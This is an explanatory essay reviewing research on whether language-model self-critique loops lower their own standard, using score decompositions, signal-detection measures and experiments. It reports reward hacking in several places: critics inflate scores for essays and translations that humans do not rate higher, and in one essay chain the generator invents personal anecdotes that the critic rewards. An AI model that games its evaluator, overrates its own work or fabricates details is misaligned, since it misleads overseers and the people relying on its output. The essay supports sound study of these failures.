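# Do self-critique loops lower their own standard?

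## What is a self-critique loop, and what would a lowered standard look like?

A self-critique loop is a procedure for improving the output of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, without a person checking every draft. The model writes an answer, the same model or a copy of it judges that answer against written requirements, and the model revises until the judgment is favourable or the loop reaches its limit on rounds. Developers run these loops while a model answers a request, and also in training, where the answers that pass are used to train the next version of the model. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on systems of this general sort and defined self-improvement so that a later answer counts as "better" because some evaluator rates it higher. So when a loop ends with a pass, the final score does not reveal whether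 the answer improved or the judge came to accept less.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model criticise its own response against a written principle and then revise it, to produce training data for a less harmful assistant. The self-critique loop took its present form a few months later in *Self-Refine*, where Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model draft an answer, write feedback on it and rewrite it, with no extra training.

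### One round of the loop

For example, in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a model revise personal essays from college applications over several rounds. The essays received an Overall score and scores on four criteria, all from 1 to 10: Conventions (grammar and punctuation), Depth (how well developed and individual the ideas are), Details (vividness) and Style (the writer's voice).

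The generator writes and revises the essay. The critic, also called the judge or the evaluator, scores it and comments on it. Pan and colleagues had one model play both roles under different instructions.

In each round, the critic receives a draft and the criteria, the written requirements that much of the literature calls a rubric, and returns scores and comments. For example, it might give an Overall score of 6 and comment that the draft's second paragraph describes a summer job as formative but has no scene to show why. The generator uses the draft, scores and comments to write a new version, which goes back to the critic. A stopping rule determines whether the loop continues. For example, the loop might end once the Overall score reaches a threshold of 8.

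Not every loop stops on the critic's verdict. Pan and colleagues ran five rounds regardless of the scores, and Bai and colleagues fixed the count at four critiques and revisions per prompt, each using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. Madaan and colleagues allowed either a set number of rounds (at most four in their experiments) or a stop signal that the model writes into its feedback. A softer critic can end the work early only if the loop stops on the critic's verdict. In a loop with a fixed count, a softer critic does harm by giving the generator less to fix.

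The critic's standard is the criteria as it interprets them, together with the threshold it applies in practice. This standard can differ from the rubric. For example, the rubric might list "vivid detail" throughout, while the critic gives an 8 in round five for detail that earned a 6 in round one. True quality is how good the essay is by a measure outside the loop, such as human ratings, a known answer or a test that the loop cannot change. A false acceptance occurs when the critic passes an essay that does not meet the criteria.

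A critic's verdicts can change even if nobody retrains it, because they depend on all the text it is given, which may grow over the rounds to include earlier drafts, earlier scores and the critic's own praise. *Self-Refine* includes this history when the model revises, but its feedback prompt contains only the task and the current draft. Pan and colleagues let the critic see up to three previous rounds. Fresh-context scoring prevents earlier rounds from influencing the critic by having it judge an answer without seeing them. A loop that also trains its critic can change the verdicts in a second way, by adjusting the critic's weights, the numbers inside the model that training changes.

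### Four ways to pass more answers without improving them

The simplest way an unimproved essay can pass is by luck. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a critic that reads the same essay twice may give it a 7 and then an 8. If the loop stops at the first passing score, each extra reading gives the essay another chance to pass. An essay with a one-in-five chance of passing at each independent reading has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent, chance of passing at least once in five rounds, even if neither the essay nor the critic changes. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) documents a related bias in loops that keep whichever candidate scores best. The loop's estimate of its own progress was too high, both in loops built on Qwen models and in the validation scores of GEPA and MIPROv2, two tools that tune prompts automatically.

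A generator can also fit its answers to the flaws of a critic that doesn't change. If the essay critic tends to reward adjectives under Details, a generator that sees its scores every round will drift towards adjectives, whether or not they make the essay more vivid. Pan and colleagues suspect that the danger is greater when one model is both generator and critic, because it is then likely to misjudge an essay in the same way in both roles.

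The critic itself may also change, either by reading the same criteria more loosely or by scoring as before but passing essays at a lower score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) describes how a critic's scoring can change. It studies the replacement of a critic by a newer version, not successive rounds of a loop, but its account of scoring applies here too. In its model, a critic assesses an answer on several qualities, weights those assessments, adds an offset and maps the result onto a scale. Changing the offset shifts every answer in the same direction and keeps them in the same order. Changing the weights makes some pairs of answers swap places. If the scale flattens, answers of different quality receive the same score.

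Their measurements show why the average score is a poor guide to which of these has happened. The newer of two Qwen versions was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations, mostly through a plain shift. The newer of two Mistral-Small versions also gave a higher average, but it gave 93 per cent of 300 research proposals the same score, while its written comments remained specific to each proposal. In the essay loop, a lower pass mark acts like a plain shift, but a looser reading of Depth alone favours well-punctuated shallow essays over thoughtful ones with poor grammar.

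The remaining way a standard can fall is through a change to the written criteria. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) call any change to the evaluator or to the definition of success a "criterion change", and distinguish it from changes to the answers or to the method of improving them. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested the effect of such a change by having four models judge whether material was safe, first under a strict rubric and then under one with looser threshold wording. Depending on the model, between 32 and 70.5 per cent of verdicts flipped, almost all from unsafe to safe. A critic that behaves like this is following its instructions, so if the standard has fallen, the cause is the person or system that rewrote them.

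All four look like success from inside the loop. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a self-play study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while hidden accuracy did not change. The additional passes therefore did not come from more correct answers, but this pattern alone doesn't show whether the judge's standard had changed.

### Taking a rise in the score apart

A small piece of algebra separates these cases. Let y₀ be the first draft and yₜ the draft at round t. Let s₀ be the critic in its original state and sₜ the critic at round t, with whatever it has read or learned since. Each score here is an average over repeated judgings, which takes most of the luck out. The loop reports the rise sₜ(yₜ) − s₀(y₀). Adding and subtracting s₀(yₜ), the score that the original critic gives to the later draft, turns this into

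sₜ(yₜ) − s₀(y₀) = [s₀(yₜ) − s₀(y₀)] + [sₜ(yₜ) − s₀(yₜ)]

The first bracket holds the critic constant and compares two drafts, so it is the gain under the original standard. The second holds the draft constant and compares two states of the critic, and any difference there is movement of the standard. A gain under the original standard can still be hollow, and a measure of true quality, q, divides it further:

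s₀(yₜ) − s₀(y₀) = [q(yₜ) − q(y₀)] + exploitation

Exploitation is the part of the original critic's approval that true quality does not match. With invented numbers for the essay:

| Who scores | First draft | Later draft | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic in the loop | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| The critic in its original state | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Human readers | 6 | 6.2 | 0.2 |

Of the reported 3-point rise, 0.2 points are real improvement, 0.8 come from exploiting a fixed critic, and 2 come from a lowered standard. The original critic, with its threshold of 8, would have returned the later draft for revision.

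All three rows can be obtained in practice. The original critic is the same model in a fresh context, unless the loop changes the model's weights, in which case someone has to save a copy before training begins. Pan and colleagues collected scores from the critic inside the loop, from the same model without the dialogue history, and from human annotators, who each saw at most one essay from any chain of revisions.

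Subtracting human scores from the critic's scores assumes that a point means the same to both. Pan and colleagues gave their annotators the same rubric as the model, which helps but doesn't guarantee this. If a critic spread its scores twice as widely as people do, it would score a real gain of 0.5 as a gain of 1, and the formula would count the extra half point as exploitation. The measure of how far the standard moves doesn't have this problem, because both of its terms come from the critic.

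Psychologists met a similar problem in questionnaires that people fill in more than once. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, define response shift as observed change that is not fully explained by change in the thing measured. In one of their examples, a patient rates back pain at 5 out of 10, then suffers renal colic, and afterwards rates the same back pain at 3, because the colic has changed what "worst imaginable pain" means to the patient. One remedy, the "then-test", dates from 1979. After the second rating, people rate their earlier state again by their present standard. Memory can distort this new rating, but a critic doesn't have to rely on memory because it can reread the old draft.

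In the then-test, the later critic scores the essay's first draft, which gives sₜ(y₀). Suppose that this score is 7.5. The standard has then moved by 1.5 points on the first draft and by 2 on the later one. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the critic has become more lenient towards the kind of essay the loop now produces than towards the first draft. The later draft's figure is the better measure here, because the question is whether that draft should have passed.

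If the rubric has changed by round t, the 2-point movement combines the effect of the new text with a change in how the critic applies a rubric. To separate the two, the critic at round t can also score the later draft with the original rubric. If it gives that draft an 8, one point of the movement comes from the rewritten rubric and one from the change in the critic.

The closest published parallel comes from robotics and driving. *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares the gain that a self-improvement loop reports with the gain measured by a "sealed" judge, which the loop can neither see nor optimise against. It divides the difference into judge error, where the loop's judge is wrong about its own data, and a transfer gap, where a real gain on those data does not carry over to new conditions such as an unfamiliar city. In one generation of a robot-arm loop, the success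 classifier accepted 65 of 196 failures. Each comparison used the same version of the judge to score the old and new policies, so the measured difference does not include any change in the judge between the two scores. But the loop also updated the classifier every generation on labels it had generated itself, so the 65 false acceptances may reflect both an older flaw in the classifier and a standard that had already shifted.

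### Leniency and drift

Leniency is a constant tendency to rate answers above their true quality. Drift is a change in the standard between rounds, and it can go in either direction. A critic may have one without the other.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, measured leniency in a single pass. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten elements. The answers were built so that the correct verdict on every element was known. The model credited 10.4 per cent of the missing elements and rejected only 0.1 per cent of those present, so on average it credited 0.46 elements too many per answer. Measuring this leniency required the correct verdicts. Zhu also computed a common reliability coefficient that does not need them, but it was 0.52 for both the model's verdicts and perfect ones.

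Such a uniform bonus cancels out in the decomposition. If the critic adds half a point to every essay in every round, both drafts receive it and the rise stays the same. The bonus can still change the verdict, since an essay worth 7.5 now scores 8 and passes. A loop can therefore accept poor work from the first round to the last without its standard falling. Detecting drift requires comparing the critic's scores with its earlier ones, for instance by having it re-score fixed answers with known human scores. Li (2026) does this for deployed AI products in *Who Drifted*.

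Research on human examiners makes the same distinction. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* treats severity or leniency as a trait of each rater that may also shift over time. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* describes "rater drift", a change in rater characteristics between test administrations, as common.

### Sensitivity and criterion

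Where a critic only passes or fails answers, there are no points to subtract. Signal detection theory, which describes how an observer decides whether a faint signal is present, supplies two other quantities. Let H be the share of good answers that the critic passes and F the share of bad ones. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

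c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0. Sensitivity, d′, measures how far apart good and bad answers look to the critic. The criterion, c, marks where the critic draws the line between them. It is zero when the line sits midway, positive for a strict critic and negative for a permissive one. (In this singular, technical sense the criterion is close to the threshold and has nothing to do with the written criteria.)

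Suppose a critic judges 100 good essays and 100 bad ones. In round one it passes 80 of the good and 20 of the bad, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 1.68 and a criterion (c) of 0. In a later round it passes 93 and 42 of the same essays. Its d′ is still about 1.68, but c has fallen to about −0.64, so the critic tells good from bad as well as before but applies a lower standard. Total passes have risen from 100 to 135 although the essays haven't changed, and false acceptances have more than doubled. Accuracy has fallen from 80 to 75.5 per cent, which on its own would suggest that the critic had become less capable. The distinction matters in practice because a stricter threshold can correct a shifted criterion but can't restore lost sensitivity.

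Experiments confirm that a language model's criterion can shift without a matching change in its sensitivity. Dong and colleagues shifted the criterion of several models by altering their internal activations, without a significant change in sensitivity. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) changed only the text around an answer. Five models checked an assistant's restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. As the assistant's account of its own checking grew more elaborate, the share of correct recommendations that the models rejected rose from 39 to 60 per cent. Accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70, while d′ went from 2.42 to 2.68. With passing counted as the positive response, c rose from 0.94 to 1.58, meaning that the models had become stricter. However, because they caught nearly every planted error in all conditions, d′ depends on a statistical correction, and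 its apparent stability is less exact than figures given to two decimal places imply.

Both rounds must test the critic on the same answers, with labels from outside the loop. Suppose instead that the later round uses the generator's newest essays, and that the generator has learned to write bad essays that the critic accepts more often. H stays at 0.80 while F rises to 0.42, so d′ drops to about 1.04 and c to about −0.32. The critic looks more permissive, although its threshold has not moved.

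## When does self-critique improve an answer?

A self-critique loop can fix only the flaws its critic detects. If the essay critic misses that the second paragraph is shallow, it may pass the essay anyway, or the loop may run out of rounds with the flaw still there. The critic may also flag something else, and the generator then rewrites a paragraph that was fine. A critic that misses a flaw is easy to confuse with one that has lowered its standard, because both pass flawed essays, but the critic that misses the flaw would have passed the same essay in round one.

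Even a fairly good critic can make answers worse on average. Suppose that a share a of first drafts is good. As before, H is the share of good answers that the critic passes and F the share of bad ones. The generator repairs a returned bad answer with probability r and spoils a returned good one with probability b. One round then changes the share of good answers by

(1 − a)(1 − F)r − a(1 − H)b

The first term is the share of drafts repaired, and the second is the share spoiled. Suppose the critic from the earlier example passes 80 per cent of good essays and 20 per cent of bad ones, and r and b are both 0.5. If half the drafts start out good, one round raises that share to 65 per cent. If 90 per cent start out good, one round lowers the share to 85 per cent, because there are nine good drafts to spoil for every bad one to repair. If 80 per cent start out good, the two effects cancel.

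### The early dispute

Madaan and colleagues tested *Self-Refine* on seven tasks and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points. When asked for a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, GPT-4 increased its coverage of them from 15 to 45 per cent. It also optimised 36 per cent of programs, up from 27.3 per cent. In dialogue, its revised replies won 74.6 per cent of comparisons with the first drafts, though GPT-4 was also the judge. Its verdicts on that task had agreed fairly well with human ones.

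Mathematics was the exception, with GPT-4 solving 92.9 per cent of the problems before self-critique and 93.1 per cent after it. ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" 94 per cent of the time, although about a quarter of its first answers were wrong, so it must have approved at least about three quarters of the wrong answers. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to over 5 percentage points.

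*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined this weakness. Models answered a question, reviewed the answer and then answered again, for up to two rounds. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require several facts). In another version, the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to stop. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

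| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds, no outside help | Correct answers decide when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

The last column shows how much a perfect critic would help. Such a critic would stop revision once an answer was right, so the damage term in the formula is zero and accuracy cannot fall. On a multiple-choice test, this stopping rule would raise the score of even a model that guessed at random. Earlier papers reported gains from such set-ups as self-correction.

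The losses without outside help varied a good deal. Huang and colleagues attribute GPT-3.5's collapse on CommonSenseQA to wrong options that look relevant and a review prompt that makes the model more likely to choose another answer. The prompt's wording also mattered. When it asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain, accuracy on GSM8K slipped only from 91.5 to 91 per cent. The GPT-4 samples were small, so GPT-4's fall on GSM8K amounts to 13 questions out of 200.

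Huang and colleagues also challenged one of *Self-Refine*'s largest gains. On the task with up to 30 concepts, Madaan and colleagues had reported a rise from 44 to 67 per cent for ChatGPT, but their feedback prompt described the task more fully than the prompt for the first draft. When Huang and colleagues moved that information into the first prompt, a single call reached 81.8 per cent, and the self-critique loop, which used seven calls, lowered this to 75.1 per cent. Most of the original gain had come from giving the model the full criteria only at the feedback stage.

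Extra model calls can improve results without any critique, so a comparison can also be unfair if one method uses more calls than the other. On GSM8K, three copies of a model that debated for two rounds produced nine responses and reached 83 per cent accuracy, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2 per cent.

A survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found similar problems across the literature. Under its test, a comparison is fair if the first draft had access to everything the correction step used. Some studies used the correct answers, which no real application has. Others let the model search the web only while correcting, although it could have searched before writing. Such a system may be useful, but its gain doesn't show that a model can improve on its best effort. Feedback from running code passes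 the test, because code execution cannot easily improve the first draft directly.

Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence that a prompted model could correct itself on general tasks without outside information. Self-correction worked with reliable external feedback or after large-scale fine-tuning. It also worked on a few unusually favourable tasks, such as those whose answers break into parts the model can check separately. They identified feedback as the bottleneck, and in a self-critique loop the critic provides that feedback.

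### The gap between generating and verifying

The hope behind self-critique is that recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned this into a measurable quantity in *Mind the Gap*. They had a generator f produce 128 answers to each question and a critic g score them, and they kept the answers that scored well. The generation-verification gap is the resulting gain in true quality, J:

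gap(f, g) = J(answers of f that g keeps) − J(all answers of f)

No revision takes place, so the measure isolates the critic. For a single question and a pass-or-fail critic, the gap can be written in the terms used above:

gap = aH / (aH + (1 − a)F) − a

Filtering answers raises the share of good ones whenever the critic passes a larger share of good answers than of bad ones. Selection is therefore safer than revision. The example critic made results worse when it sent drafts back to a generator whose drafts were 90 per cent good, but filtering those drafts would raise the good share to 97 per cent. A lower standard reduces the gain from filtering. When half the answers are good, this critic raises the good share by 30 points. If it becomes more permissive and passes 93 per cent of good answers and 42 per cent of bad ones, the gain falls to 19 points, although its ability to tell good answers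 from bad has barely changed.

Whether a real model has such a gap depends on the task. On trivia questions, Song and colleagues found gaps below 1 point for every size of Qwen-2, an open-weight model. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either. Checking a full Sudoku grid is much easier than solving one, but on four-by-four puzzles only the largest models benefited from this. The biggest Qwen-2 solved 8.8 per cent of the puzzles and gained 17 points from selection, while the smaller versions gained nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that most models were trained on examples of checking mathematics, but not Sudoku.

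They also varied the generator and the critic independently. The gap grew as the critic became more capable and shrank as the generator did, because a stronger generator makes subtler mistakes. A critic that was adequate for last year's generator may therefore miss more of the errors made by this year's stronger one.

Song and colleagues had models filter their own answers, trained them on the ones they kept, and repeated the process. On GSM8K, the gap in accuracy between the kept answers and the full set fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of all sizes. The answers also became less varied, possibly because the models failed to recognise rare correct ones. Each updated model was also the next round's critic, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the decline came from weaker judgment and how much from answers that had become harder to tell apart.

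In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models pick the best of several answers they had written, then compared each pick with a random one. In 54 of 56 experiments, on models up to GPT-4-Turbo, the model's pick was not significantly better. This doesn't show that the models had no advantage over random choice. The strongest models did have a small advantage on nearly every task, and it tended to grow with capability.

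### Errors a model could find but does not look for

A critic may miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to see it, or because nothing prompts it to look. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separated these explanations by planting the same error in two places. In one condition the error was in the user's message. In the other it was at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. Tsui defined the self-correction blind spot as

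1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message)

Across 14 open models without training in extended reasoning, correction rates were on average 64.5 per cent lower for errors in the model's own reply than for the same errors in a user's message, a gap called the blind spot. At that rate, a model that corrects 80 per cent of errors in a user's message would correct only about 28 per cent of them in its own reply. The knowledge needed to correct the errors was clearly present in the models, because adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent.

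Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In typical fine-tuning sets, the median example contains no words that mark a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however". Training one Llama model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent. Reasoning models, which see many such corrections in training, had a small or even negative blind spot. The 2023 results therefore can't be applied unchanged to models that check their work as they go.

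For a self-critique loop, the finding is partly reassuring. A critic that receives the draft in a new prompt, as in *Self-Refine*, already has the easier condition. But most of the experiment used errors that the models had not made themselves. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the errors they had the knowledge to catch. The rest may be beyond them, in which case a new prompt won't help. (Leniency towards one's own work is a separate problem, which concerns how a critic scores what it reads.)

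### When the comments are right and the revision still fails

The formula at the start of this section also depends on the generator, through r and b. Two studies from 2026 gave the generator better feedback than an ordinary self-critique loop could provide, and both found limits on what revision achieved.

*When Does Critique Improve AI-Assisted Theoretical Physics?* (Niarchos, Papageorgakis and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called SCALAR on three textbook exercises in quantum field theory and string theory. One model, the generator, attempted each exercise. A critic commented on each attempt, and a separate judge scored it out of 100 against a reference solution. With a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 as both generator and critic, the average score rose from 67.3 on the first attempt to 80.7 on the last. An 8-billion-parameter generator with the same critic gained about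 as much.

These gains don't show what a model can do alone, because the critic had the reference solution, although it was told not to reveal it. The run also stopped once the judge passed the answer, much like the experiments that used correct answers to decide when to stop. Niarchos and colleagues compare this setup to supervised tutoring.

The negative result is more informative. On the hardest exercise, from string theory, both DeepSeek generators tended to stop improving at about 63 points, even though the critic had the answer. The larger model did better than the smaller one on easier material.

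Harsher criticism did not help. The researchers gave the critic five styles, from lenient to adversarial. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the generator and the stronger Sonnet 4.6 was the critic, gentler styles produced higher average scores, but style had no significant effect on how many runs passed. Style made no reliable difference for either DeepSeek generator. A separate judge decided which runs passed, so the experiment tested the tone of the comments, not the passing threshold.

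The choice of judge mattered much more. On the hardest exercise, Sonnet passed about 1 per cent of Haiku's runs, while another model, QwQ-32B, passed 31 per cent of the same runs. Both judges used the same scoring scheme and reference solution, so critics with identical written criteria can apply very different standards.

Revision can also remove or weaken good parts of an answer. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five deep research agents, systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. A judge model graded each report against criteria that experts had written for the question. In the condition closest to self-critique, the agents were told only to reflect on the report and revise it. Only one of the five then covered noticeably more of the criteria, by 3 to 4 points. Depending on the agent, revised reports did worse on 8.5 to 20.5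 per cent of the criteria that the originals had fully or partly met. Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research returned a report with no citations 68 per cent of the time.

More precise feedback made the agents' answers worse on more of the criteria they had already met. When a comment named one missing point, the agents added it more than 90 per cent of the time but did worse on an average of 31 per cent of those criteria. Some of that decline may be noise in the judge's grading, but noise alone can't explain why LangChain's Open Deep Research did worse on 8.5 per cent of criteria after a general instruction to reflect and on 38.6 per cent after a specific comment.

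Chen and colleagues reduced the damage by giving the revision to a separate model that was better at following editing instructions. For two agents, this cut the share of broken criteria from more than a quarter to about a tenth, and coverage rose by 5 to 6 points. For OpenAI's agent, however, the share of cited claims that their sources supported still fell by 30 points. The agents were mostly systems from 2025, and OpenAI's ran on the small model o4-mini, so the exact rates may not hold for newer ones. But any critic that checks only whether the generator has dealt with the last complaint can pass a report that no longer meets criteria it met two rounds earlier. To avoid this, the critic has to check every criterion again in each round.

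### Conditions under which critique helps

Self-critique works best on tasks where something other than a model's opinion can show that an answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,250 papers, summarize the lesson as "no external signal, no reliable improvement". They found strong results for code, which can be run and tested, and for formal mathematics, where a proof checker allows many rounds of repair with almost no risk of accepting a false improvement. By 2026, nearly every new system in the survey based its critique on an outside signal, such as a retrieved document or a program's output.

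The signal used for critique has to be independent of the answer. Chen and colleagues note that if a model writes both a program and its tests, the tests may share the program's mistakes, in which case passing them proves little.

Without outside evidence, self-critique works best when the criteria are explicit and easy to check. A critic can check whether a sentence contains all 30 required words, but "Make this more helpful" gives it much less to check. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2023) found in *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement* that models responded to that goal by adding detail, which made answers longer and sometimes took them off topic. Asking for politeness, necessary information and no digressions worked better.

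A critic can also be good at judging one quality of an answer and poor at judging another. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation, covering nine models and seven language pairs, in which revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. Faithfulness to the original improved less and not as consistently, a difference that a single overall score would hide.

Recent models still find it difficult to judge open-ended work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and a human expert is estimated to score 77. Because there were so few pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way. A commenter on the LessWrong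 post about *TASTE* objected that both the researchers and the model had too little basis for their judgements, estimating that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and noting that the model wrote little reasoning.

If the researchers' preferences count as correct, choosing the right option from a pair 60 per cent of the time corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.36, compared with 1.68 for the essay critic in the worked example. With a neutral threshold, a critic this weak would pass 57 per cent of good answers and 43 per cent of bad ones. If the generator is as likely to spoil a good answer that is sent back as to repair a bad one, a round of revision would do more harm than good whenever more than 57 per cent of the drafts were already good.

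## Do the critic's scores rise when quality does not?

A critic too weak to tell good answers from bad ones can still score each revision higher than the last. Two experiments from 2024 showed this by comparing the critic's scores with an outside measure of quality over successive rounds. The gap between the two measures widened in both experiments, probably for different reasons.

### The essay experiment

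In a July 2024 paper, Pan and colleagues started with 23 application essays collected in 2019, before applicants had chatbots to help them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each revised every essay five times under four setups, which combined a generator that saw either one or three previous rounds with a critic that saw either one or three. This produced 92 chains per model, each made up of the original essay and its revisions. Twenty-three annotators with a background in the humanities graded the essays in shuffled order, with three annotators per essay.

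The critic and the annotators gave the original essays roughly the same scores. As GPT-3.5 revised the essays, the scores from the critic in the loop rose well above the annotators' scores. In the last round, the annotators' scores fell while the critic's stayed level. But when the same model read each essay in a fresh context, its scores stayed close to the annotators'.

The fresh-context critic's scores for the later essays roughly matched people's, so flaws in that critic can't have inflated them much. The critic in the loop had the same weights, rubric and essay, and differed only in having the earlier rounds in its context. Most of the rise in GPT-3.5's scores that quality doesn't explain therefore seems to come from a change in the critic's standard. Pan and colleagues present these results as curves, so an exact split between the two causes would be guesswork.

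With GPT-4 the gap was smaller. The critic still gave higher scores than the annotators in the middle rounds, but the annotators' scores rose later. Human ratings may also overstate true quality. In one published chain, the critic asked for personal anecdotes in a general essay on happiness. The generator invented a lonely college semester, and the critic raised the essay's Depth score from 6 to 9. The next revision added a lawyer friend named Lisa. An annotator who saw only one essay from the chain could not know that the applicant had never mentioned either.

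GPT-3.5's critic was more accurate on some criteria than on others. On Conventions, the critic's and the annotators' scores both kept rising. On the other three criteria, the annotators' scores stopped rising after the first revision or fell in the last few rounds.

Another chain shows how scores on these looser criteria can climb. In the essay, an applicant fails at leading a school choral speaking team and then learns to do it better. The critic, which could see up to three previous rounds, gave these scores:

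| Criterion | Original | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 | Revision 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Depth | 6 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Details | 5 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Conventions | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The critic faulted the original for lacking vivid sensory descriptions. The first revision is close to a paraphrase, with the same wind, rain, muddy clothes and headache. Yet the critic credited it with "vivid sensory descriptions" and raised the Details score from 5 to 8. Its next suggestion was to add more reflection on how the experience had shaped the applicant's leadership style. The generator appended two general sentences about this, partly in the critic's own words, and the critic raised the Depth score from 7 to 9.

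At the next step the generator returned the essay unchanged, and the critic took one point off Depth and two off Details. A single chain can't show whether the longer history or chance caused the drop. A two-point change on identical text is large compared with the gains being measured.

### A shared flaw or a changed context?

Pan and colleagues attribute the inflated scores to misjudgments that the model makes as both writer and critic. These push the text towards a "shared adversarial example", an essay that both roles overrate. But a flaw in the model's weights should also appear in a fresh context, and the critic did not overrate the text there. If the two roles do share a misjudgment, the conversation must have helped to produce it.

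The results for equal histories fit this. When both roles saw the same number of previous rounds, the GPT-3.5 critic's scores still diverged from the annotators', and they diverged more with three shared rounds than with one. A critic that has read its own advice may give an essay marks for following it, even when a reader who never saw the advice finds only two bland sentences about leadership. Such a critic's standard has changed, because it has started to reward progress instead of the quality that the rubric describes.

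The results for unequal histories are harder to explain. When one role was given three rounds of history and the other was given one, the gap between the critic's scores and the annotators' was no longer statistically significant. Yet a critic given three rounds has plenty of context that could influence its scores, regardless of how much the generator is given. Pan and colleagues had expected shared history to matter because, as it grows, the instructions that distinguish the two roles make up a smaller fraction of each role's input. Even so, they call some of the trends with context length and model size counterintuitive.

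The contrast may also be weaker than it looks. Each arrangement had only 23 chains per model, and a gap can be similar in size under two arrangements even if it is statistically significant under only one.

A cleaner test would keep the essay the same and vary only the history the critic sees, for instance by pairing the essay with the conversation from a different chain. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. They labelled fixed texts as revisions with a low earlier score, and seven of eight models marked the texts lower than without the label. Context can therefore change a critic's standard on an unchanged text, though in that case it made the critic stricter.

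### The translation experiment

In the other experiment from 2024, the critic never saw an accumulating history. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, had models revise their own work for up to ten rounds. They studied six models and three tasks: translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, writing a text that contains about 30 given concepts, and competition mathematics. They defined a model's self-bias as its average overestimate of its own answers:

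Bias = (1/n) Σᵢ (E[θ̂ᵢ] − θᵢ)

Here n is the number of answers, E[θ̂ᵢ] is the critic's expected score for answer i, and θᵢ is that answer's true quality.

For translation, the critic listed errors, subtracting 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one. Scores ranged from 0, for a perfect translation, to −25. For most of the data, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a reference replaced human judgment. As a check, one graduate student scored 50 Yoruba-to-English examples from before revision and after ten rounds.

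| Model | Own score, before → after | Human score, before → after | Bias, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −6.92 → −0.52 | −15.0 → −15.1 | 8.06 → 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | −2.61 → −0.03 | −22.2 → −21.9 | 19.6 → 21.9 |
| Gemini | −8.92 → −0.72 | −17.3 → −18.3 | 9.62 → 17.6 |

After ten rounds, GPT-4 scored its translations as almost free of errors, although the student annotator still marked them down by 15 points. GPT-3.5's bias grew least, but its scores for its own work started near the top of its scale and had little room to rise. (For Gemini's first drafts, the average model and human scores imply a bias of 8.4, not the published 9.62.) With one annotator and 50 examples, a one-point change in the human scores means little. But the scores GPT-4 and Gemini gave themselves rose by 6 to 8 points, and the automatic metric also showed no improvement in their quality.

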